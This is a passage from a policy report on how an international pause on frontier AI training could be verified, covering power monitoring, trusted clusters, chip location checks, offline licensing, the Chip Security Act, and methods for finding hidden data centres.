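*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of control methods, warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and that classifiers may get worse as the two kinds of work become more alike. The experiments on power use offer limited reassurance because Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used ordinary training, where the developer supplies the correct text. They came closest to reinforcement learning when they mixed training with inference, which was one of the disguises they tested. An honest reinforcement-learning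 run would therefore look somewhat like a disguised run of ordinary training.

The site-wide meter would probably do worse. Inspectors would use it to look for a cycle of about one second, but a step of reinforcement learning can take minutes because the model has to finish its attempts before the developer can update it.

Rule-makers also have to decide which computation to count. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 10²⁵ FLOP, four-fifths of it to generate the model's attempts at tasks. If the rule counted only the updates to the model, the run would count as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer could make it five times larger before reaching a limit of 10²⁵. If the rule counted everything, inspectors would need to know what happens to the text a cluster produces, since the same answer could go to a customer or into a training run. MIRI's draft treats reinforcement learning as training,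 so inspectors enforcing it would face this problem.

Checking whether a model's weights change is more promising than classifying the work. In reinforcement learning, developers must send the updated weights back to the chips that generate the attempts, or the model will keep learning from an old version's attempts. Shavit's snapshots would show that the weights on those chips had changed. Slow links would also help, because sending a new trillion-weight model to each group of chips would take 4.4 hours over the link in the earlier example. A treaty could therefore require every chip used for inference to run a model from an approved list, and have inspectors check that it does.

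Developers could get around part of this. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, which would pass quickly through a slow link. A developer could also send an approved model's attempts to a hidden cluster and train on them there during the pause.

Reinforcement learning also makes training transcripts harder to verify. The model produces the data during training, so a developer can't submit a hash of it beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious way to adapt the hash defence to reinforcement learning.

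### Keeping models and methods secret

Companies and governments object that inspectors could steal trade secrets and model weights. A single theft of weights could give a rival the result of a billion-dollar project.

Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes at first. A hash commits the developer to a particular transcript without revealing its contents. To test the transcript later, the developer loads it onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The machines re-run chosen segments and report whether the results match the transcript.

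Baker and colleagues describe how two governments that distrust each other could share such a cluster. The inspecting side supplies the machines and guards them so that nobody can make them report false results. The inspected side controls the room around them, searching people as they leave, blocking radio signals, and limiting how much information can go out. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to build computing infrastructure that both sides trust, and it would have to be powerful enough to repeat parts of very large training runs.

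Limits on how much information inspectors can take out protect a model's weights very well. At one megabyte a day, copying a trillion-weight model would take more than 5,000 years. The limits protect ideas much less, since a description of a better training method might fit on a page and an inspector could remember it. Companies may therefore have more reason to worry about their algorithms than about their models.

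Probes and taps installed for inspection could also be used to spy or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one simple, published design, scan the devices for additions, take some apart at random, and keep them off the internet. Even a power probe used only for inspection could reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. But they found that cutting their measurement rate by a factor of 256 made little difference to accuracy, so inspectors could use slower probes, which should reveal less. A site-wide meter that takes two readings a second would reveal even less.

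### Combining the methods

None of these methods is good enough alone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors, combined with re-running
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer is designed to check whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether any data centres went undeclared. The layers would use different methods, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time.

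The layers are less independent than that calculation assumes. Taps and sensors may depend on the same trusted clusters for analysis. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, and a government could choose loyal ones or threaten their families. The scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. That suits a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but MIRI's draft would require supervision of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

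Scher and Thiergart largely agree with Baker and colleagues about which methods governments could use immediately. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and inspectors could also visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart stress that this kind of access can often make up for missing technology, if governments are willing to grant it.

They were more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about attaching secure devices to existing chips. In November 2024 they estimated that one version, which could check a chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, would take less than two years to design and test. Eight months later Baker and colleagues still listed designing network taps and analyzing their data as open problems, and expected that states could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

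Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a well-resourced state could probably fool a classifier that relies on power measurements. The 2026 experiments suggest that the method works better than they expected, but none of them tested it against such an opponent. Kimpson did not let his simulated violator adjust its disguise in response to the detector, as a real government would.

If a pause began soon, the most practical way to allow inference would be to divide clusters into small groups of chips joined by slow links, and have resident inspectors watch the cables. Site-wide power meters could also be used from the start, since they are cheap to install and a false reading would only prompt a closer look. Clusters for models that need fast links across thousands of chips would have to stay off until inspectors had taps or snapshots they could trust.

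## Can the chips themselves enforce a limit?

Most of the checks described so far need people at each site and a government that keeps letting them in. Some of that work could move into the hardware through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report or limit where it runs or what it does. RAND and CNAS each published a survey of these mechanisms in January 2024, and both proposed chips that work only with an up-to-date digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) reports that CNAS expected a secure version built into new chips to take two to four years, and that RAND was most concerned about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

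Location checks have come furthest since then, and Nvidia already offers a version to its customers.

### Timing a signed reply

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that differs from chip to chip. In a location check, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most this far away:

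10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km.

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hong Kong.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or its owner may have delayed the signal. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. Inspectors can get a tighter estimate by assuming typical internet speeds, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner with a private high-speed line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Using several servers narrows the area to where their circles overlap. Even so, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles,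 as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the original case for this method in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends it over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake. The method is also inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100.

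A chip's signed reply is harder to fake than a serial-number sticker. The indictment in the Supermicro case alleges that the defendants sent real servers to China and showed inspectors replicas with copied stickers. The replicas could not have signed such a reply because they did not work.

### What a location check leaves out

A chip can respond only while it is switched on and connected. The check therefore can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, where smugglers are most likely to divert them. It also couldn't monitor a cluster whose operator had obeyed an order to switch it off, so inspectors there would still need seals and cameras.

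Location checks would help most under a pause that let companies keep running existing models. If a violator took 20,000 chips out of declared clusters, those chips would stop responding from their declared sites. Few chips stop responding for legitimate reasons. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a country with a million chips would lose about 4,500 a year, so 20,000 missing at once would stand out. A patient violator could instead report a few hundred working chips as broken each month, so inspectors would have to see the chips reported as broken.

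For chips that are switched off, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that needs no electronics. An official picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy. Under a pause, the owner could bring them to the resident inspectors instead.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to relying on location checks alone, but a much weaker one to using them only to keep a register of chips accurate.

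### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would let an authority stop chips without visiting them. Petrie describes a simple version, which manufacturers could add by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in control software:

1. The authority issues a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The authority signs the file with its secret key.
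2. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, its own identity number and whether it has used the licence before.
3. The chip records the licence as used and counts down the cycles as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another valid licence.

The authority stops a cluster by issuing no more licences. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner controls the chip's connections, so they could block a command to stop, but they can't forge a licence.

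Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 performs about 1.7 billion a second, so the licence would last:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds, or about a week.

Stopping smuggled chips within a week would greatly improve on current export enforcement, but it would be too slow for a strict pause. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach MIRI's limit in about seven hours, so its licences would have to expire within that time.

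Licences that short could exhaust the chip's memory. The chip must record used licences somewhere the owner can't alter, and Petrie guesses that it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, weekly licences would last almost two years, but seven-hour licences only 29 days. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it needed a licence and resume work only after the authority had signed that number. This would remove the need for a record but require a dependable connection to the authority.

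Owners might also save up licences before a pause. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing new ones only after the chip has proved that it used the old ones.

The biggest drawback for a pause is that this design can't tell training from inference. An authority that withheld licences would stop both.

### Who would hold the keys?

Petrie would have licences issued by a regulator rather than by chip manufacturers, which might hesitate to refuse a customer. He suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group, to protect against a stolen key.

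The number of signatures a chip requires would matter even more in a treaty between the United States and China. If every licence needed both governments' signatures, either government could shut down the other's clusters by refusing to sign, which would enforce the pause against a government that wanted to leave it. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own clusters running, and the mechanism would add little.

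The treaty would also have to cover the chip manufacturer's signing key. A chip accepts new firmware only if its manufacturer has signed it, so anyone with Nvidia's key could sign firmware that omits the licence check. China would have to trust that Nvidia would never do this under pressure from Washington, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to sign changes to the rules on a chip, which would deal with this problem if that requirement applied to all firmware.

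### A sealed processor that counts

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious mechanism that could distinguish permitted from forbidden work. They would seal each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor." All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign it, and check it against rules.

The guarantee processors would enforce a limit on training by counting the operations that went into each result. Suppose three chips work on part of a model. Their guarantee processors issue signed receipts for the operations each chip performed, and the next processor adds them up. At the end, the developer can show inspectors a receipt confirming only that the total was below the limit. The processors could also block any step that would take the run over the limit.

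The governments in charge could change the rules through software updates. Owners would have to install these updates on schedule, for example every three months, or their chips would stop. If a licence expired, the chip could fall back on a minimum set of rules that still allowed it to run approved models. A pause could then stop training without stopping inference. But owners might refuse updates to the minimum rules, so mistakes in those rules would be hard to correct. An approved model might also turn out later to be dangerous.

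A developer could try to evade the limit by training several models that each stay below it and then combining them, since each processor would count only the computation for one model. Governments could compensate by setting a lower limit, which would make each model smaller. Petrie and colleagues expect that combining smaller models would produce a less capable system.

They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but think strong physical security and reliable ways to check the rules could take several years to develop. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests certifying guarantee processors much as cryptographic hardware is certified under the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard. No standard yet exists for the tamper protection an AI chip would need.

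### Caps on group size

A simpler rule would limit how many chips can work together. The chips in a group would encrypt their traffic so that only members could read it, and would send data to other machines only slowly. RAND described a similar idea in 2024 as a "fixed set". The rule would have the same effect as the slow links that inspectors could install between groups, but nobody would have to watch the cables.

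The cap involves the same trade-off, because a group of chips small enough to enforce a strict limit may not have enough memory for the largest models. A group of 16 H100s, for example, could run a model with a trillion weights only if its owner stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which makes the weights less precise.

For a pause with a low limit, capping how many chips can be connected in a group is more promising than counting operations, because each chip only has to check which other chips it is connected to. The chips would still need secure identities, and owners could still try to train across groups using methods that send little data between them.

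### An owner with a laboratory

All these mechanisms have to work on a machine that belongs to the person they restrict. The owner of a chip can open it, measure its signals and try again on another one. For location checks, the most direct attack is to extract the chip's secret key, which would let the owner move the chip and leave a decoy to answer the server. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem with the method.

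Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's current security features were not designed to stop an expert attacker with physical access to the chip. They suggest that such an attacker might read the chip's keys with focused ion beams or laser microscopes. They propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. The many small processors inside it race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. Each check uses a new random number that changes the conditions of the race, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded answer.

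Tee and Happel tested chip fingerprinting on 24 Nvidia H200s in 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. But nobody knows whether the fingerprints would stay distinct among millions of chips, or whether a chip's fingerprint would stay the same as it aged or changed temperature.

Timing is also a serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on a few thousandths of a second. If an owner could finish the test 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise the danger and say that researchers would need to attack the method repeatedly before anyone relied on it.

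Sealed enclosures are the other main defence. In Petrie and colleagues' design, sensors would detect an attempt to open the enclosure and trigger the erasure of the secret keys. They could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses in it. The mechanism could reduce the number of physical inspections a treaty needs, but early versions would still require occasional ones, and inspectors would need a register to know where to go.

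The threat from tampering depends on who does it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes chips that switch off outside permitted areas, accepts imperfect security because the aim is to reduce the number of usable smuggled chips. A smuggler would struggle to tamper with thousands of them. A government could set up a laboratory to do it, but if the laboratory unlocked 50 chips a day, it would need 400 days to prepare a secret cluster of 20,000.

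A flaw in the software would be worse, because an attacker could exploit it on every affected chip at once. In 2021, for example, Nvidia programmed some gaming chips to slow down when mining cryptocurrency, but within weeks it mistakenly released a test version of its own software that removed the limit.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have focused on location because they want to stop smuggling. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them.

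On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed from lawmakers to enter the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this makes passage much more likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Both houses still had to vote on the package.

The Act would require less than its supporters suggest when they talk about tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose timed signals or periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them. The Act's main requirement does not call for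 a chip that stops working. It also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, whereas under a treaty China would want the same checks on chips in the United States.

The chip industry's public and private views of the bill seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

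Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the requirement as part of a wider push to improve compliance with export controls.

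TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program only reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. The program can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the generation that includes the H100. Nvidia will also inspect some customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia also gave no starting date.

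### Kill switches and buyers' trust

A chip that can report its location can't necessarily be switched off remotely, but buyers may suspect that it can. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security risks, including a "backdoor". The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that outsiders could control its chips.

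A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post against building kill switches into chips. He wrote that hackers and hostile governments would find and use the switches, which he compared to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber accepted software that let customers monitor their own machines, as long as its use was optional. That distinction is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires some customers to install its monitoring software, although the software can't switch anything off.

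Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed AI agreements and counted four that include kill switches and three that include offline licensing. Petrie and colleagues concede that requiring a licence for all use of a chip effectively creates a remote off-switch. Even a location restriction can become an off-switch, because whoever runs the landmark servers can disable a chip by refusing to respond to it.

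Reber's warning about hackers applies less directly to licences, because a licensed chip accepts no command to stop. But an attacker could steal the licensing keys, or keep the authority from issuing new licences until those on chips around the world expired. Longer licences would protect hospitals and banks from such an outage, but would also give a violator more time to train. The best compromise may be long licences for small groups of chips and short ones for large clusters.

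Sellers also fear losing customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who voted in Congress for strict controls on satellite exports in 1998, says foreign companies responded to those controls by advertising satellites without American parts. It warns that the Chip Security Act could help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that location checks would let BIS approve more exports because officials could see which chips had been diverted.

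Under a pause that China joined, buyers couldn't avoid the restrictions by switching to Huawei, because Huawei's chips would need the same functions. It would be harder to convince each side that the other's chips had no hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the complete design, monitoring the factories that make the security parts, and letting experts take finished chips apart to check that they match the design.

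### The chips already sold

The world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 of them, or about 0.5%. Most of the rest would need a software update or an added device before any of these schemes could cover them.

Petrie thought existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they already had the right security features, and Nvidia's published documents suggest the H100 does. The chip must reject firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older versions, and have some memory the owner can't rewrite. The firmware update that adds licensing would raise a counter in the chip to prevent the owner from reinstalling the old firmware, and the chip could then send inspectors signed proof of the update.

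The owner would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but that would not persuade someone who bought smuggled chips and expected no support from Nvidia. Under a treaty, inspectors could require the update at every declared site and ensure that chips without it stay switched off.

If a chip lacks the necessary features or is too easy to tamper with, engineers could put the security outside it. Petrie and colleagues suggest replacing a server's network card, which connects it to other machines, with one that acts as a guarantee processor for the whole server. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would protect it until better enclosures were available. The existing stock would need about 2.5 million of these cards, one for each server. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether external devices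 could cover every type of chip.

Waiting for owners to replace their chips would be slow. If every new chip had these functions from 2027, and Nvidia kept producing at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, those chips could make up about half of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028. The older chips would still be a danger, and if the treaty also stopped chip production, no new chips would replace them.

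Fitting external devices at the largest declared clusters first would cover the most computing power for the least work. Undeclared chips would get neither the update nor the device.

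## Could a state keep a training cluster hidden?

A state that signed a pause could declare most of its AI chips and secretly keep training on the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the methods inspectors could use to find the undeclared chips. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. If a state did try to hide its sites, they can't rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden.

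A comparison of eight proposals divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The proposals focus most on the first. If every new chip is monitored, inspectors need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the treaty starts, because hidden sites can't get new ones after that.

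### Following the sales records

Chip sales leave records. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million have an identifiable corporate owner. Chinese customers hold another 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. (Epoch AI's totals are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.)

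Chips with no known owner in Epoch AI's ownership count are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI calculates this group by subtracting the purchases it can attribute from total sales, so the group includes the chips of every buyer too small or too private to appear in public accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that small cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Others belong to projects that governments promote in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. The group also includes Tesla's chips, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

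Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Errors in the count can be that large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that until April 2026 the total counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, because Epoch AI had not subtracted all of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The count also excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered. At the end of 2025 Nvidia's stock of undelivered hardware was worth $21 billion, so inspectors would have to count chips in warehouses as well as in data centres.

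Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their data centres are spread across many countries.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, building permits and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's AI chips, the same share as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, when the catalogue covered 13 American sites. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

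The number of chips outside the catalogue has probably grown, even though their share of the world's stock fell from 85% to 54%, because Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output implies that the stock roughly doubled in 2026. Most of these chips are not hidden. They are missing because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Its coverage is much thinner in China, which has only three of the 86 sites, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats Epoch AI's Chinese figures as a lower bound.

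Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. When researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images, then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

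Analysts can also estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But the method depends on recognising the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one kind of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

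Searching a whole country for unannounced sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is the main evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and software that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the boundary rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

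Cooling needs also suggest a boundary near that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents takes up only about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires large cooling towers or chillers. This equipment looks out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks unremarkable from outside.

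Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips yet have no obvious cooling fans outside, one of the usual signs of a large site. It expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack. Until then, Koopmanschap and Barten's view that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts looks too confident.

False alarms are another problem for a nationwide search. If software scanned a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 to rule out.

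### Electricity and other signals

Most buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre draws a nearly constant load. Inspectors with access to utility records could therefore look for large, steady customers. A 10-megawatt load is easy to see but could also belong to a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. They also cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. At 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, a data centre is hard to tell from the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

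Utility records work best when combined with satellite images. If each method wrongly flags 1% of a million buildings, and the errors are unrelated, both methods would wrongly flag only about 100 of the same buildings, few enough for inspectors to visit.

Outsiders can take satellite images without permission, but they need the host country's cooperation to get utility records. Those records also omit sites that generate their own power, as legitimate data centres increasingly do. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 are meant to run entirely off the grid. To monitor such sites, inspectors would need to check fuel deliveries, permits and images of power equipment, and they could not treat an independent power supply as suspicious in itself.

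Other sensors are better at confirming a suspicion than at searching a country. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Vibration sensors might reveal machinery underground if someone can place them close enough. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little about training at a single site, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

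### People who know

A secret cluster needs people to build it, supply it and run it. If each person had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, a cluster involving 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, and one involving 50 people a 39% chance. Small sites are therefore harder to find through informants too. The true chances would depend on how well the treaty protected informants and on what their government might do to them or their families.

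Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants and intercept messages. American, British and French intelligence discovered the enrichment plant Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow before it began operating. That case is encouraging, but it is one-sided evidence because nobody can list the secret plants that agencies missed.

Spending can also reveal a hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $380 million for a 10-megawatt data centre. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending from its auditors and lenders, but a government could put it in a secret military budget.

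Scher and colleagues propose combining all these sources with challenge inspections and reports from owners. A tip is useful evidence only if inspectors can reach the building while the chips are still there, so the right to inspect undeclared sites matters as much as the search for them.

### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten use the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt of power. They think even a site with a tenth as many chips would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal.

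Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days, but would need eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *Keep the Future Human*. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching a violation of the higher limit. Satellites and electricity records are not enough to enforce MIRI's limit, because clusters far too small for them to detect could still exceed it within weeks.

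Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation. They also consider only AI chips made for data centres. Their estimates for deliberate concealment are the least certain, because there is little public research on it.

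### Secret chip factories

A single search is enough only if hidden sites can't get new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today. Such a plant is large and complex, and it would depend on the same few suppliers of machines, memory and packaging as every other maker of AI chips. They expect secret factories to become feasible if less advanced chips are ever enough to break the limit. By then, though, the clusters that could break it would be smaller and harder to find than the factories.

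A known factory that produces more than it declares is a more immediate danger. A standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres has room for roughly 150 processor dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950. If two-thirds of the dies worked, and each chip used two dies and had half the speed of an H100, one wafer would yield the equivalent of 25 H100s. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would take 400 wafers, less than a day's output for a factory that processes 20,000 a month.

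Inspectors need to count output at processor and memory factories as well as at packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. This seems feasible while so few plants can make advanced chips, though it could affect phone and car makers whose chips come from the same production lines.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, a task that needs 10,000 chips now would need:

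10,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 1,100 chips after two years.

The threefold figure usually comes from Epoch AI's 2024 research on language models. Epoch estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was closer to fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to a task that needs 10,000 chips now. The last column shows how soon a task that now needs 100,000 chips would need only 10,000, the size at which satellite detection starts to fail.

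| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halves every 14 months) | 5,500 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 2,500 | 625 | 156 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold (halves every 5 months) | 1,900 | 360 | 70 | 1.4 years |

If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a treaty that began with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to lower it to about 10²³ after two years to keep that ability out of reach. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI would leave unsupervised, could perform 10²³ FLOP in about six months. Unlike the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, which officials had to keep raising, this one would have to keep falling, towards a level at which officials could no longer find violators.

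These rates may be too high for a world under a pause. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If that holds, a ban on large runs would slow the improvement, at least for methods that help mainly at large scale. But their study covers progress from 2012 to 2023, not the later reasoning models.

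Newer hardware also provides more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has about 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with about 680 for CoreWeave's older H100s. A building just large enough for satellites to recognise can therefore hold more computing power with each generation of chips. A halt to chip production would stop this trend, but algorithms could still improve.

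### Training across distant sites

A developer can also divide training among several sites. Google used more than one data centre to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, but those were huge sites with very fast private links. Other developers have trained models over the ordinary internet by having each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others.

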